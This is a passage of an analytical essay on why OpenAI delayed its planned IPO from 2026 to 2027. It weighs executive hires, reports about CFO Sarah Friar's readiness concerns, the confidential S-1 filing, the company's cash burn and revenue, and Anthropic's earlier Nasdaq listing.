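The second hire adds much less evidence than the first, because OpenAI announced them together and the same plan or the same growth could explain both. Treating Dale and Gaylor as two independent signs, each as strong as in the first calculation, would overstate the chance at about 58%. Similarly, the Journal mentioned the hires alongside what its sources had said about an IPO, so readers who already believed those sources shouldn't have become much more confident because of the hires.

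The starting figure of 30% is probably too low for OpenAI, because Reuters' October report and Friar's remark on television were already much better evidence of a listing than the two appointments.

The same method shows why the hires are such weak evidence of when OpenAI will list. If OpenAI would have been 90% likely to make them whether it planned to list in late 2026 or in 2027, learning of them doesn't change the relative odds of the two dates.

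### Intending to list and being ready to list

A company may intend to list but be unable to do so on time, so even good evidence of its intent doesn't show that it is ready. To be ready, it must be able to produce audited accounts, run tested controls and report to investors on a public company's schedule. Hiring a chief accounting officer suggests that the company wants to be able to do these things, but it may also mean that it can't do them yet.

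Dale would have had seven to ten months between leaving Block and a listing in the fourth quarter of 2026, compared with the two-year average that Faralli and Finamore found. That date is still possible, because a new executive can arrive late if other people have already done most of the work. Uber submitted its confidential draft in December 2018, about three months after Chai started, and listed the following May.

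Outsiders couldn't tell in January whether that was true of OpenAI. They would have needed to know whether its auditor had finished auditing three years of accounts under the standards for listed companies, how long it took to close its books each quarter, and how many of its controls had passed testing. OpenAI had published none of this, and outsiders couldn't infer it from the two new executives' résumés.

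## How ready did OpenAI prove to be during 2026?

By early June 2026 OpenAI was ready to give the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, about two months sooner than a fourth-quarter listing required. It didn't list that year, and by December it was aiming for the first half of 2027. The reason for the delay is harder to establish, because OpenAI has published almost nothing about the state of its accounts and controls. Much of the evidence is Friar's remarks, some public and others that unnamed people passed to reporters.

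### A private round that bought time

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In January the Journal's sources had thought the round could take most of the year.

The $122 billion made an IPO less urgent. In February, OpenAI planned to burn $25 billion of cash during 2026, according to *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At that rate, the money would last almost five years. But much of it was due to come from Amazon and Nvidia, which also supply OpenAI with cloud computing and chips. Friar saw this overlap as a potential risk, according to *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (Outlook Business, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information.

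### Friar's reported doubts

In early April The Information reported that Friar had told colleagues OpenAI would not be ready to list in 2026. She thought too much procedural and organizational work remained and worried about the risks of the company's spending. She questioned whether slowing revenue growth could support Altman's plan to spend about $600 billion on servers. Altman wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter.

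The April report came from one news organization citing unnamed people, but the date it gave fits what Reuters reported in October 2025, when Friar was already looking at 2027. Dale had left Block only about five weeks before the April report, so Friar's doubts were probably not a reaction to something he found in OpenAI's books. She seems to have thought all along that 2027 was more realistic.

The Information also reported that Altman had left Friar out of some important meetings, including discussions of infrastructure and capital strategy, and that she now reported to one of his subordinates instead of to him. If so, that was itself a readiness problem, because after a listing Friar would have to certify that important information reaches the people who prepare the company's reports, and few decisions affect those reports more than server contracts.

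The Wall Street Journal then reported that Friar had privately suggested listing in 2027 because OpenAI could not yet meet the reporting standards for public companies. This is the most direct evidence that the accounting work was behind, but it is a second-hand account of a private conversation.

Altman and Friar replied that they were "totally aligned" on buying computing power. That answers the suggestion that Friar opposed the spending, although they could have disagreed earlier and settled it since. It doesn't answer the reports about the listing date or the reporting standards, because a finance chief can want as much computing power as possible and still think the books aren't ready for the SEC. They also had a strong reason to appear united, since they might soon have to sell shares to investors together.

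Friar spoke on the record to the Associated Press that month, in a story ABC News published as *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). She declined to give a date but said "I want us to be ready" and that OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for example by measuring revenue as a listed company would have to. Her remarks are compatible with the leaks, because a company can measure revenue correctly, which is a large part of the job, while many of its controls are still untested.

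A columnist in The Information's newsletter called Friar "vulnerable to replacement" and doubted that she and Altman could credibly pitch an IPO together. Both still had their jobs in December.

### What the June submission showed

OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) quotes a statement on OpenAI's website, in which the company said it was announcing the filing because it expected the news to leak. OpenAI had not decided when to go public and said "it may be a while", because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. But the filing gave it the option to do so sooner.

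In May a jury found that Musk had filed his lawsuit against OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed it. This removed one of the obstacles the Journal had listed in January.

Two days after the announcement, PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'* (2026) reported that Altman had given employees that looser deadline, which would cover a listing in December 2026 or May 2027.

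The SEC expects a confidential draft to be substantially complete, with audited accounts, though a company may omit periods it expects to replace before filing publicly. OpenAI's submission therefore suggests that an auditor had signed off on at least some full years, and that lawyers and accountants had drafted a description of the business and its risks. That is an achievement for a company with OpenAI's contracts. But a company can submit a draft without an auditor's opinion on its controls, and without showing that it can close its books every quarter on a public company's schedule. The SEC may also have raised difficult questions about the accounts afterward, which would stay private for now.

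Anthropic announced its own confidential submission on 1 June, a week before OpenAI did, and listed 171 days later. At the same pace, OpenAI would have listed in late November, within the quarter the Journal had reported. The date of OpenAI's submission therefore can't explain why it didn't list in 2026.

### A finance team of about 200 people

Five days before the filing announcement, OpenAI (2026) posted a recording of Friar describing her department to students at the University of California. She said it had about 200 people and called it "quite lean". The total includes an economic research team and a pricing team, which many companies keep outside finance, so fewer than 200 people were working on the accounts.

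Friar said OpenAI makes up for the small numbers partly with its own tools. Every quarter she sets aside time for the staff to experiment with them, because people had told her they were too busy to learn. One result was a custom version of ChatGPT for investor relations. During a fundraising round, the team gave it the company presentation and the documents prepared for investors, and told it to be "a little salesy, but not too salesy" and to admit when it didn't know an answer.

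At a meeting in South Korea, investors handed Friar two pages of questions in Korean. She photographed them with her phone, and the tool translated and answered them. She also wanted it to reply aloud in Korean, but her interpreter preferred to give the spoken replies.

The tax staff used to look up the current version of each form on the tax authority's website and fill it in by hand. They have automated both steps and now check the forms the software fills in.

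Friar's comments on auditing are the most relevant to an IPO. Accountants usually test a sample, perhaps 10 invoices out of 1,000, because nobody has time to read them all. If 10 of the 1,000 invoices are wrong, a random sample of 10 will miss all of them about 90% of the time. Friar pointed out that an AI agent could read all 1,000, and she expects this to make controls much stronger.

However, reading every invoice won't reveal a bill that a supplier hasn't sent yet, or settle whether a data center contract is a lease. The agent is also a control itself, so the company would have to show its auditor that it works reliably and that nobody can change its instructions without approval. Friar described what the technology makes possible, but she didn't say how many of OpenAI's controls used it or had passed a test. Her talk is therefore better evidence of how the team works than of whether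 it was ready.

### New directors and departing executives

On 21 July OpenAI added two bank CEOs, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both its nonprofit foundation and its business. Vélez founded the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs BNY, a large US bank that holds securities for investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called the appointments the clearest sign so far from OpenAI's governance that a listing was coming.

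It has the same weakness as the January hires, since directors who understand finance are also useful to a company raising large sums privately. But both men run listed companies, so they know what a chief executive has to certify and how investors react to a bad quarter. That experience would help OpenAI's board oversee the preparations, though it couldn't speed up the testing of controls. By then, Bloomberg was reporting that OpenAI could list as soon as 2027.

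Management changed much more than the board. Fidji Simo, the second in command, went on medical leave in April and left in July, but remained an adviser. In August OpenAI lost Denise Dresser, its revenue chief, and Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, along with several people who worked on safety and ethics. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributed the changes more to strategy than to turmoil. One of its unnamed sources described them as an overdue clearing out of underperformers, though anyone close to the remaining leadership would have reason to describe them that way.

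At least one of the exits wasn't voluntary. Brockman called Dresser in August, eight months into her job, to tell her that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Dali Rajic, former president of the security company Wiz, replaced her.

None of the departures Axios listed was from the finance team, but they still matter for an IPO because the finance staff depend on the revenue chief to estimate future sales. Rajic would be new to running the sales organization when OpenAI's bankers started asking for forecasts. An S-1 also has to describe the executive officers, and investors tend to ask why so many of them are new.

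### "A public company in 2027", or sooner

On 19 August Friar told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", according to CNBC, which cited two people familiar with her remarks. This statement is stronger evidence than the April leaks because she made it to the whole staff and it matched what the company later said in public.

Friar also left open a listing in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). She said annualized revenue had risen 35% so far that quarter, and revenue from business customers 50%. But faster growth wouldn't have helped if she still believed that OpenAI couldn't meet public reporting standards in 2026. Either the finance team had made progress since April, or she was giving employees an encouraging version of the timetable.

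Friar called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise" and said the $122 billion gave OpenAI flexibility over when to go public, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). She told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first, though the Journal had reported in January that OpenAI's executives were privately worried about that.

Anthropic had just passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time. It made a small operating profit in the second quarter, while OpenAI's losses grew sharply. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was probably about $6.5 billion. Yang Liang (2026), of the Chinese news site DoNews, summarized a later report by The Information that put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion, up roughly 50% from the second quarter's implied $6.7 billion. Subtracting the other quarters' revenue from OpenAI's full-year forecast gives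 about $6.3 billion. Working back from third-quarter revenue and growth gives about $11 billion for Anthropic's second quarter.

Lichtenberg reports that in September Altman told Fortune's editor that listing in 2026 would be ill-advised. Altman had therefore accepted Friar's date within about five months of the report that they disagreed over it.

Brockman also said at a Wall Street Journal conference on 4 November that he believed OpenAI would be "ready" for an IPO in 2027, and he answered yes when asked whether it could list then. That is as close as OpenAI has come to saying publicly that it wasn't ready in 2026, though he could have meant the business as a whole rather than the accounts. Kitson adds that OpenAI was seeking more private money partly in case the 2027 listing slipped.

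On 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved the listing to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) presented this as a delay from 2026, but it only narrowed the timing that Friar and Brockman had already given. On 8 December Brockman was less specific, saying only that 2027 was the most likely year.

If OpenAI lists after mid-February, investors will see the results of Dale's first year-end close there before they buy.

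### The finances behind the 2027 date

OpenAI's finances looked worse by December than they had when it filed. It expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had planned, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its third quarter compared badly with Anthropic's:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
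|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | Nearly $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | About 50% | About 50% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $567 million |

Both companies were growing at about the same rate, but OpenAI lost $1.35 for every dollar of revenue and Anthropic lost about 3 cents.

Then OpenAI's revenue growth stopped, at least for a while. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the Journal reported on 3 December. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. AI stocks fell on the report, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, before growth stopped, and that advertising was growing fast.

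OpenAI had been telling investors to expect revenue of about $105 billion in 2027. If annualized revenue starts the year at $50 billion and rises in a straight line, it has to reach $160 billion by December to produce that total. OpenAI has grown that fast before and could do so again, but giving public investors that forecast after two flat months would be dangerous, as Gaylor knows from DocuSign.

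Private investors were already hesitating. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the Financial Times report. A financial adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy clients had shown interest. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that two investors thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion. That would still be well above its March valuation.

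OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, Yang reports, enough to last more than two years at the rate it expected to spend.

### Changing what the company measures

On the day of the Journal's revenue report, Brockman sent employees a memo about becoming a public company. He made "time-discounted revenue" the main goal, meaning a dollar of sales counts for less the later it arrives. He told staff to stop chasing measures such as weekly users, which still have to be turned into revenue, and to plan for the next six months instead of the next two years.

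OpenAI is better off making this change now than after an IPO, when dropping a familiar number would alarm investors. But the change also means OpenAI was still deciding how to judge its business six months after submitting its draft S-1.

Friar told an Axios conference the same day that advertising revenue had reached an annualized $3 billion. That figure is the $8.2 million advertisers spent on one day, the Monday after Thanksgiving, multiplied by 365. Friar said she didn't want to "oversell it" and warned that the business would take a while to sustain that rate. On 8 December, Brockman gave a range of $2 billion to $3 billion. SEC staff read such statements when they review a company's draft filing, so OpenAI needs to choose its numbers carefully and may have to explain Friar's figure.

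### Anthropic lists first

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026), and closed at just over $97.

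Anthropic's IPO valued it at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had first expected, and by early December its market value had slipped to $1.4 trillion. The Financial Times reported that the lower price had made investors more cautious about OpenAI too. One investor in both companies said OpenAI's target was too close to Anthropic's value and that the two "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

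### Who was still in charge of finance in December

Friar was still speaking as chief financial officer on 3 December. It isn't clear whom she reports to. The Altman subordinate mentioned in the April reports was most likely Simo, who oversaw business operations and has since left. The Financial Times reported in December that Brockman now runs more than half of the company. It listed computing, product and revenue among his areas, but not finance.

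There is no public sign that Dale or Gaylor has left, and neither was among the departures Axios listed in August. This is weaker evidence that they remain than it would be at a listed company, because OpenAI could lose either of them without announcing it.

### Why OpenAI waited

The most directly supported explanation is that OpenAI's controls weren't finished. It is based on the Journal's report about Friar and is consistent with how little time Dale had. But unfinished controls wouldn't have prevented a listing, as CoreWeave's IPO showed. Disclosing material weaknesses would have drawn far more attention to OpenAI than it did to CoreWeave, so the unfinished controls may have made Friar prefer a 2027 listing without ruling out one in 2026.

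OpenAI's financial results explain less of its original decision against a 2026 IPO than the December headlines suggest. Altman ruled out 2026 in September, soon after annualized revenue climbed to about $50 billion, so the flat months that followed can't have been the reason. The losses, which were growing by the summer, might have been. OpenAI had enough cash to wait for a quarter that would look better in an S-1. Dina reports that the company had earlier signaled it might wait until 2027 to get a higher price.

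Market conditions were poor by the time Anthropic listed, with US share indexes hitting seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Yet investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's stock, so they were willing to invest in a large AI company, at least one close to breaking even. A second huge AI offering in the same weeks would also have competed for the same investors' money. That was a good reason not to list in November, but OpenAI had already settled on 2027 as the likely year by August.

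In June, OpenAI said it was waiting because it preferred to stay private, which fits Altman's lack of enthusiasm for running a public company. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with reports that he was pushing in April for a fourth-quarter listing. The March funding round probably influenced the decision more than his preferences did. Once OpenAI had the money, listing in 2026 offered little that it couldn't get by waiting, and waiting gave Friar the extra time she had reportedly wanted since the previous October.
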